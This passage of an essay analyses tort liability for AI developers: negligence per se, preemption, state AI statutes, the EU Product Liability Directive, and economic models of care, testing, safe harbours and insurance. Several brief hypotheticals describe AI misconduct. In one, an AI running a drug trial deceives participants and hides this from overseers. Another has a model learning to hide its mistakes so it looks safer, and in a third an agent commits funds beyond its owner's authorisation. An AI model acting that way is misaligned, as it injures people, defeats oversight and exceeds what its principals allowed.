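Breaking a safety statute, unlike breaking a voluntary standard, can establish breach by itself under the doctrine of negligence per se. In the New York case *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), the court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by law was negligence in itself. The plaintiff must still prove causation and show that the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred.

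Two other New York cases limit the doctrine. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient sued a man who had treated her without a medical licence. The state's highest court held that jurors could not infer negligence from the missing licence, because it did not show that he had treated her carelessly. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), the court excused pedestrians who had broken a statute by walking on the wrong side of the road, because traffic on the correct side was much heavier and obeying would have been more dangerous.

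Under the reasoning in *Brown*, a developer that fails to file a required report has broken the law, but the omission is weak evidence of whether its model was safe. A rule about the model's behaviour fits the doctrine better. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to maintain a protocol for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts, and it lets injured users sue. An operator with no protocol would be much like the buggy driver without lights.

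American courts generally treat a statute as a minimum, so a company can obey it and still be negligent. Under a similar rule in the Restatement, a product that violates an applicable safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses, while compliance is only a factor for jurors to consider.

Legislatures sometimes give compliance more weight. Michigan once protected drug makers from most injury suits if the Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug, but has since repealed that rule. Texas presumes that a car meeting federal safety standards is not defective, but the plaintiffs in *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021) rebutted that presumption with evidence that a federal standard was inadequate.

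### When federal law displaces the claim

Federal law can also bar a state negligence claim altogether, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt state claims expressly, or a court can find that they conflict with federal law or that Congress has taken over the whole field. UnitedHealth used preemption to defeat most of the claims over nH Predict.

The Supreme Court has held that federal regulation bars some injury claims but not others. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a crash argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. The Court rejected the claim because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several restraint systems, and a jury verdict requiring airbags would have defeated that choice. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court allowed a claim over a drug's federally approved warning label because the manufacturer could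 have strengthened the warning without breaking federal law.

An AI developer could invoke *Geier* if a federal agency deliberately let it choose between, say, two ways of testing a model. Voluntary guidance like NIST's would not support that argument, and an executive order normally would not either. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot abolish state negligence law by executive order.

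### What the states have enacted

None of the five state laws often described as setting standards for AI creates a general duty of reasonable care that an injured person can enforce.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Effect on a private injury claim |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it | Leaves existing claims in place; compliance is no defence |
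| Texas, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | In force since 1 January 2026 | None directly; its defences apply to penalties sought by the state |
| California, AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Removes one defence |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No private claim over safety frameworks, but the published frameworks are possible evidence |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 |

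Colorado came closest to writing a duty of care into statute. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required the developer of a high-risk AI system to use reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and a developer that met specified requirements was presumed to have done so. The duty covered only discrimination, so it would not have helped the patient in the triage case if the model had failed men and women equally. The legislature postponed the law. Governor Jared Polis then signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

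The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), contains no duty of reasonable care. Developers must give deployers information about a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Deployers must tell people when an automated system will influence an important decision about them, explain an adverse result within 30 days, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules. If someone sues for discrimination under Colorado's existing laws, the court must divide the fault between developer and deployer, and any contract that makes one pay for the other's discrimination is void.

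*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticises the replacement law for dropping the duty of care and the requirement that deployers run risk management programmes. But the replacement does contain a useful definition of human review, under which the reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. A court could reasonably borrow this definition to decide whether UnitedHealth's physicians had really made its coverage decisions, although the Colorado law would not govern that case.

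Under the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a court must presume that a defendant used reasonable care unless the state proves otherwise. But the act's main prohibitions require intent, such as developing a system with the intent to encourage suicide or unlawful discrimination. Carelessness alone does not violate these prohibitions, so it is unclear what the presumption adds.

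The Texas defence for following a framework is also limited. A defendant escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI guidance or another recognised framework. Following the framework is not enough if somebody else finds the violation first. The defence also covers violations discovered through testing or users' feedback, which gives companies a reason to look for problems. Negligence law may not give them that reason when test results become evidence against them. However, the defence applies only when the attorney general seeks penalties, which run up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure. The statute does not give a family a new claim over a death, or give the company a defence if the family sues.

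AB 316 does apply to private suits in California. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, presents this as a guardrail that will remain useful as the technology changes. The barred argument was already weak, like Air Canada's suggestion that it was not responsible for its chatbot. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else. A lawyer can therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did, and judges will have to decide how much that differs from arguing that the model acted by itself.

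SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate developers of the most capable models. SB 53 requires the largest of them to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The version that New York's legislature first passed would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been close to a negligence rule enforced before anyone was hurt. The amended law does not contain that prohibition.

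Normally, a company that breaks its own policy has not necessarily been negligent, as the Indiana Supreme Court held in the Wal-Mart case. But under California's SB 53, a large developer that ignores its published framework has broken a statute, and a plaintiff might then claim negligence per se. The statute defines catastrophic risk mainly as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident, so a court would probably conclude that the legislature was not trying to prevent a single suicide. The claim would be much stronger after a disaster of the kind the statute describes.

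### The argument in Congress

Federal legislation could change these rules. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September 2026. The proposals differ on whether federal law should add to state liability or replace it.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that they would also face audits twice a year, and that labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected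 to the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The quoted words probably would not affect ordinary negligence law, because it applies to everyone and does not target AI development. SB 53 seems much more likely to be affected. AB 316 is harder to classify because it covers people who only use AI as well as those who develop it.

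*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft, reported in September, that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Whether injured people would gain from the draft depends on whether they could sue over a breach of the new duty. If only a federal agency could enforce it, they might lose state protections and get no claim in return. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would instead make it easier to sue developers for damages.

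Supporters of a single federal rule argue that developers cannot sensibly train one model to satisfy fifty state legislatures, and that conflicting rules would slow American companies competing with foreign rivals. Opponents reply that Congress has not passed a substitute, so displacing state law now would leave a gap. The supporters' case is stronger against detailed state statutes on model development than against state negligence law, because companies already sell cars and drugs nationwide under fifty versions of tort law.

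Some proposals would create a safe harbour, a rule that protects a defendant who has followed specified practices. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025, for example, would have shielded developers from some suits over professionals' use of their products if they published specified information about their models. A safe harbour assures companies of protection if they take the required precautions, but it removes the liability incentive to do more.

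Suppose the tests in a published standard would prevent $5 million of expected harm per developer, and a further test outside it would prevent another $3 million. If 50 of 100 developers run every test under ordinary negligence law and the rest run none, the law prevents

50 × $8,000,000 = $400,000,000

of harm. If a safe harbour persuades 90 developers to run the standard tests and none to run the extra one, it prevents

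90 × $5,000,000 = $450,000,000

which is better. But if 60 developers were already running every test, ordinary negligence law would prevent $480 million and the safe harbour would make things worse. So the case for one depends on how careless the industry currently is and on how much of the danger the standard covers. With AI the second condition is difficult to meet, because the standards are new and the models change quickly.

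### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so European claimants will not have to litigate that question, which Judge Conway and Judge Kuhl answered differently. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

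Liability under the directive does not depend on carelessness. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of the people it is meant for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss or damage to reputation.

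The directive also helps claimants get evidence, which the company usually holds. If claimants present enough to make a claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

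In the triage case, a European patient could ask for the vendor's test results. The vendor could still argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence. The vendor could not avoid liability by arguing that the defect came from a later update it controlled.

Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that meets officially recognised European standards is presumed to satisfy the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standards cover them. This presumption helps a company against a regulator, but it is not a defence to a claim for damages, because a system can meet every requirement and still be less safe than people are entitled to expect. Breaking a requirement affects such a claim more directly. The Act classes emergency triage systems as high-risk, so once its duties for such systems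 apply, a vendor that ignored a relevant one could face the directive's presumption of defect.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People whose losses fall outside the product rules, such as a rejected job applicant or the publishers in the Munich case, must still rely on other laws. Where they have to prove negligence, national courts decide what reasonable care requires.

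## What do these rulings give frontier developers reason to do?

A frontier developer has to decide whether to release a model based on how it expects courts to judge that decision later. The rulings so far give it a strong reason to fix a known danger when the fix is cheap, because plaintiffs have done best when they could name such a fix. They give it much less reason to look for unreported dangers, or to spend heavily on preventing a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

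### How developers have responded so far

Most of the evidence about developers' responses comes from court filings. Ramakrishnan cites seven complaints, over suicides and killings, alleging that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market. In one of them, First County Bank also alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board while knowing that OpenAI had cut testing short. In its answer to the Raines, OpenAI said that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health, and that its published safety scorecard showed GPT-4o had passed. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Each developer argued that it had taken reasonable precautions, and a company needs a testing record to make that argument.

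Lawsuits may also have changed products. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT about a month after the Raines sued, but the company was also facing bad publicity, so it is hard to know how much negligence law contributed. Nobody seems to have measured whether the threat of liability has delayed a release or persuaded a developer to skip a test. Claims about either effect rest mainly on economic theory.

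### The economics of care

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, built the standard model. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, set aside fairness and legal costs and compared how well the two rules encourage people to reduce accident losses. Suppose a company spends x on care, and p(x) is the chance of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

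x + p(x)h

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability the company pays both, so it chooses that level. Under negligence the court requires that level, and a company that meets it pays no damages. Spending less would save a little on care but expose the company to liability for h, so it complies. In the simplest case, the two rules therefore produce the same care.

Negligence and strict liability give developers different incentives when a court cannot see what a developer did or work out what it should have done. Jurors can find out whether a developer ran a well-known test, but they can hardly judge whether its researchers thought hard enough about how a model might deceive its testers, or whether it should have paid for research into a better safety method. A developer gains little from such precautions under negligence, whereas under strict liability any that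 prevent accidents save it money.

Negligence also does little to discourage a company from doing too much of something risky. Suppose a developer could earn $3 million by selling a carefully tested AI agent to another thousand businesses, but those sales would still cause an expected $4 million of harm to strangers. The developer has taken reasonable care, so under negligence it pays for none of that harm and expands. Under strict liability it would expect to lose $1 million, so it wouldn't expand. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues that courts should stop reserving strict liability for unusual activities.

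Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, similarly argues that a negligence court can fault a frontier AI developer for omitting a precaution but not for carefully building something dangerous. Ramakrishnan replies that the decision to sell a product can itself be careless, as Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) about drugs too harmful for anyone to use. Judge Conway's ruling in *Garcia* partly supports this, since she found that releasing the app had created the risk. In *Walters*, though, Judge Cason refused to find negligence merely because OpenAI had released a model it knew would make mistakes. A plaintiff would probably need evidence that the remaining risk outweighed the model's benefits.

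Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability ignores benefits the developer cannot charge for. If the agent would bring other people $5 million of such benefits, selling it to the thousand businesses would be worth a net $4 million to society, but strict liability still prevents the sale. Shavell would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits. This works in theory, but Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could target the subsidy precisely enough. The government would have to reward a developer for letting its model write code that most people use harmlessly and a few use in attacks.

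### Harms larger than the company

Shavell's basic comparison assumes that the company can pay for whatever it breaks. Suppose a $100 million precaution cuts the chance of a $500 billion harm from 0.1% to 0.05%. It saves, in expectation,

(0.001 − 0.0005) × $500,000,000,000 = $250,000,000

so under Hand's formula the developer should take it. Now suppose plaintiffs can never collect more than $50 billion, because that is all the developer and its insurers have. If the developer skips the precaution and courts always find it negligent, it expects to pay

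0.001 × $50,000,000,000 = $50,000,000

which is half the price of the precaution. A developer interested only in money would skip it. Plaintiffs will sometimes fail to prove the omission, too, and if they succeed only one time in four, the expected payment falls by three quarters.

| Most that plaintiffs can collect | How often they prove the omission | Expected payment without the precaution | Is the $100 million worth spending? |
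|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Always | $500 million | Yes |
| $500 billion | One time in four | $125 million | Yes, narrowly |
| $50 billion | Always | $50 million | No |
| $50 billion | One time in four | $12.5 million | No |

If the developer has $50 billion to lose and plaintiffs can prove their case one time in four, it would spend no more than $12.5 million on a precaution that saves $250 million. Courts could make up for the failures of proof by using punitive damages to quadruple the award, but that adds nothing once the company is bankrupt. Plaintiffs might also collect far less than a developer's market value suggests, because much of that value is expected future profit, which a disaster could destroy.

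Strict liability makes this problem worse. A careful developer would still have to pay if the disaster happened, so the precaution would cut its expected payment only from $50 million to $25 million, rather than to zero as it would under negligence. The precaution becomes worth its cost once plaintiffs can collect $100 billion under negligence, but only at $200 billion under strict liability.

Ramakrishnan illustrates the point with a developer worth less than $1 trillion. It can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury to find it not liable, and even a small chance of saving the company is worth a lot. The argument depends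 on whether jurors can recognise care after an enormous disaster, which may be too much to expect.

Causation is a further obstacle for plaintiffs. Read strictly, the rule requires that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the disaster. A precaution that halves the risk would have prevented it only half the time, so the developer in the example would never pay damages. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this rule. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), the Second Circuit allowed jurors to infer causation when a careless act had raised the risk of a particular kind of accident and that kind of accident then happened.

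A developer awaiting a judgment it cannot pay has even less to lose, and Ramakrishnan worries that it might rush into something riskier in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### Testing, or choosing not to know

Testing protects a developer when it finds a problem that is cheap to fix. The trouble arises when a developer can save money by not looking. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw that would do $200 million of harm. A $2 million test would find the flaw, and fixing it would cost $10 million, so looking and fixing costs $3 million on average and prevents $20 million of harm. If victims of an untested model can prove negligence only one time in ten, a developer that doesn't test expects to pay

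0.1 × 0.1 × $200,000,000 = $2,000,000

and saves $1 million by staying ignorant. If courts more readily treated the missing test as careless, so that victims won one time in four, the expected payment would be $5 million and the developer would test. The more consistently courts ask what an AI developer should have known, as the *K.G.M.* jurors had to ask about Meta, the weaker the incentive not to know becomes.

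The incentive to avoid testing is strongest when a test might reveal a problem that is too expensive to fix. A developer that finds such a problem and releases the model anyway has created the kind of record that attracted larger punitive awards in Viscusi's experiment. Ramakrishnan adds that regulators can demand tests from carmakers and drug companies, whereas AI developers have had no comparable regulator. Strict liability would not solve the problem, because it would make evidence that a model causes harm even more costly to its developer.

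A similar incentive affects how a company releases a model. It can log what people do with the model if it sells access through its own servers, but not if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to prove that the attacker had used a published model, so the causation requirement favours publishing the weights, which is the riskier release. Under negligence, jurors can at least count that choice against the developer.

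*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) would make logging part of reasonable care for AI agents. In one of its cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A log would show when the agent went beyond what he had authorised. If courts adopted Yao's standard, a developer that kept no logs would find it harder to defend a negligence claim.

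Another response is to require the tests. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) finds, in a theoretical model, that compulsory testing or regulatory approval is not enough by itself. Combining compulsory testing with liability comes close to the best outcome when tests are cheap, even if developers cannot pay for all the harm they do. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on developers that failed to investigate or disclose an injury, or that never hired credible independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors who had hired no evaluators could be personally liable. The company's bankruptcy would then no longer protect them, although they could pay only a tiny fraction of the loss.

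### Will published frameworks become the yardstick?

Developers now publish safety frameworks and test results, partly because California's SB 53 requires the largest of them to do so. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards already have legal force through negligence law, and that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. It relies partly on research into nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good governance records helped operators. That research is relevant, but nuclear operators must keep many of those records anyway. No ruling against an AI developer has yet depended on a published framework, and under *Wal-Mart v. Wright* a company's own rules do not set the legal standard.

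A developer's published test results may matter more as claims that plaintiffs can check. OpenAI says GPT-4o passed its mental health tests. If an expert for the Raines reran their son's conversations and found that the model often failed, the passing score would be evidence that the test was too easy. This gives developers a reason to test for harms that occur in real use, such as those in long conversations with distressed teenagers, and not only for harms that are easy to measure.

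Plaintiffs can also compare one developer's framework with another's. If a competitor has published a precaution that works, a developer will find it hard to argue that the precaution was infeasible, just as the radios on some tugs counted against the tugs without them. Ramakrishnan proposes a statute that would add penalties after a catastrophe if the developer lacked a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might plausibly have prevented the harm. The statute would spread good methods quickly. It would also make each new precaution more expensive for the whole industry, so developers might hesitate to adopt one first, or might describe their methods vaguely.

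### Judging conduct or judging results

Choi values negligence because it directs attention to the people who build a system. Under a customary standard, a developer's experts would have to testify about what the industry does, much of which outsiders now cannot see. Courts could still condemn plainly unacceptable practices, and Choi wants the field to compile lists of these, as the FTC and the Center for Internet Security have begun to do for cybersecurity. Ramakrishnan adds that plaintiffs who must prove fault have more reason to uncover and publicise what a company did, and that the harm to its reputation may deter it more than the damages award.

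But if no developer buys the $100 million precaution, a court that defers to custom will excuse them all. Independent experts may also be hard to find. Many people at the organisations that test frontier models used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to the models. Choi accepts that anyone who thinks AI is not ready for public release should prefer strict liability.

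*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes that an AI system be considered negligent if it causes injuries more often than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same thing. Suppose people drive 900 million miles in a city and injure 900 others, while driverless cars drive 100 million miles and injure 40. The combined rate is 0.94 injuries per million miles, so a new system that causes 0.8 would not be negligent. If driverless cars later cover half of the billion miles and both injury rates stay the same, the combined rate falls to 0.70 and the same system would be negligent.

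This standard is attractive because nobody has to examine the inside of a model or find dozens of comparable ones, and companies have a reason to release any system that makes people safer overall. In *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis told Corporate Crime Reporter that there would be no liability even if a self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone, as long as the system beat the current baseline. The victim would bear the loss, as the man behind the van does when a court looks only at a fleet's average record.

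The approach is also much harder to apply to a chatbot than to a car, because nobody knows how often human confidants encourage suicide, per conversation or per person. A catastrophe that has never happened has an injury rate of zero, so developers could not use the standard to anticipate the harms that worry Weil.

### Paying for near misses

*Your AI Breaks It?* (Weil) compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already bring strict liability. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that strict liability would make developers bear the risks they create and would be easier to apply, because courts would not have to decide what reasonable care requires. Strict liability would also reward research into new safety methods, while a negligence court would expect only established ones. Choi's objection that strict liability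 merely penalises developers who lack safety knowledge is weaker over a longer period, because they could acquire that knowledge.

To deal with harms too large to pay for, Weil would use punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, hides this from its overseers, and injures 100 participants. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. If jurors conclude that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm was

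0.002 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $2,000,000,000

and each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages. The award comes while the company can still pay it, so this approach addresses the weakness that the $50 billion example exposed.

An award of $2 billion is the right size only if such a case is certain to reach judgment. If the developer expects only one near miss in four to lead to a judgment, the award would have to be $8 billion to have the same effect on its decision. Even $2 billion is 200 times the compensation, and Weil acknowledges that courts dislike high multiples. Courts also require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, which Weil expects plaintiffs will seldom prove. Jurors would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that never happened, although Weil replies that a regulator must make the same estimate earlier and with less information.

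Weil concedes that the plan fails if catastrophes arrive without smaller warnings. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also accepts that developers might eliminate embarrassing small failures without reducing the large risk. For example, a model that learned to hide its mistakes better would look safer under this rule. He proposes punishing most heavily the failures whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely, but this requires knowledge that researchers do not yet have. According to a notice from Harvard College (2026), he was still presenting the plan in February 2026, together with compulsory insurance that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

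### Protection in exchange for precautions

Others worry more that juries will punish sensible companies or keep useful products off the market. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, argues that jurors without expertise will judge decisions so long afterwards that developers may learn little from a verdict about what to do now. It wants experts to set standards in advance and keep updating them. The complaint about delay is fair, since the Miami jury ruled on Autopilot more than six years after the crash.

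The best historical evidence for protecting developers from lawsuits comes from vaccines. In 1986, Congress limited lawsuits against vaccine makers and set up a compensation fund for people injured by vaccines. Ramakrishnan cites law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom's finding that research then flourished, several new vaccines won approval and prices partly stabilised. But regulators test vaccines before they are sold, and the fund pays injured people without proof of fault. Without similar conditions, protecting AI developers would serve the public less well.

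In 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield frontier developers from liability for very large harms if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill would remove ordinary negligence liability in cases where developers' limited assets already weaken it. In the $500 billion example, a developer that was careless but not reckless would expect to pay nothing. By contrast, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products.

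Kierans and colleagues prefer to link liability protection to inspection. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident and requires insurance, and they suggest that a federal body certify developers' safety practices. Weil rejects the comparison because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI safe. This objection seems decisive against a cap today, but not against inspections.

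*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues for keeping general negligence law unchanged because large companies influence early technology statutes, which then lock in those companies' designs and burden new competitors. This argument counts against both special liability for AI and a safe harbour whose certificate only a large developer can afford. It is less persuasive for catastrophic harm, where general negligence law has the weakest effect.

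### What insurers are doing

In theory, an insurer could inspect a company's safety work and charge less if it is good, which would reward care that courts never see. But American insurers have mostly begun by excluding the risk. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses from ISO (the Verisk business that drafts insurance forms, not the standards body). Insurers can add them to commercial general liability policies, which cover ordinary businesses when they injure people or damage property. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Another applies to injuries from a company's products and completed work.

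Insurers already use these clauses. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August and found no replacement cover from insurers operating under state-approved terms. This is a small share, since millions of American businesses buy liability insurance. But by November the exclusions were also spreading to professional liability policies, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*. Some British insurers have instead begun to write AI cover explicitly into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

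Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the exclusion clauses cover. If a contractor's AI software drafts a safety notice and a worker is hurt after reading it, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of AI, and the contractor could answer that it arose from an incorrect notice, regardless of who wrote it. The exclusions mostly affect deployers, giving them a reason to demand that developers cover their losses. If a small deployer has no insurance and few assets, an injured person also has more reason to sue the developer.

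Weil's insurance requirement would change a frontier developer's incentives more directly. An insurer able to pay the whole $500 billion loss would charge at least $500 million for the risk, or at least $250 million if the developer took the precaution, so the developer would spend $100 million on the precaution to get the lower price. However, insured losses from all the world's natural disasters have recently run at somewhat more than $100 billion a year, and no insurer could credibly promise $500 billion for one company. With $50 billion of cover, the discount would shrink to $25 million and the developer would skip the precaution again. The developer would need $200 billion of cover for the discount to match the cost of the precaution.
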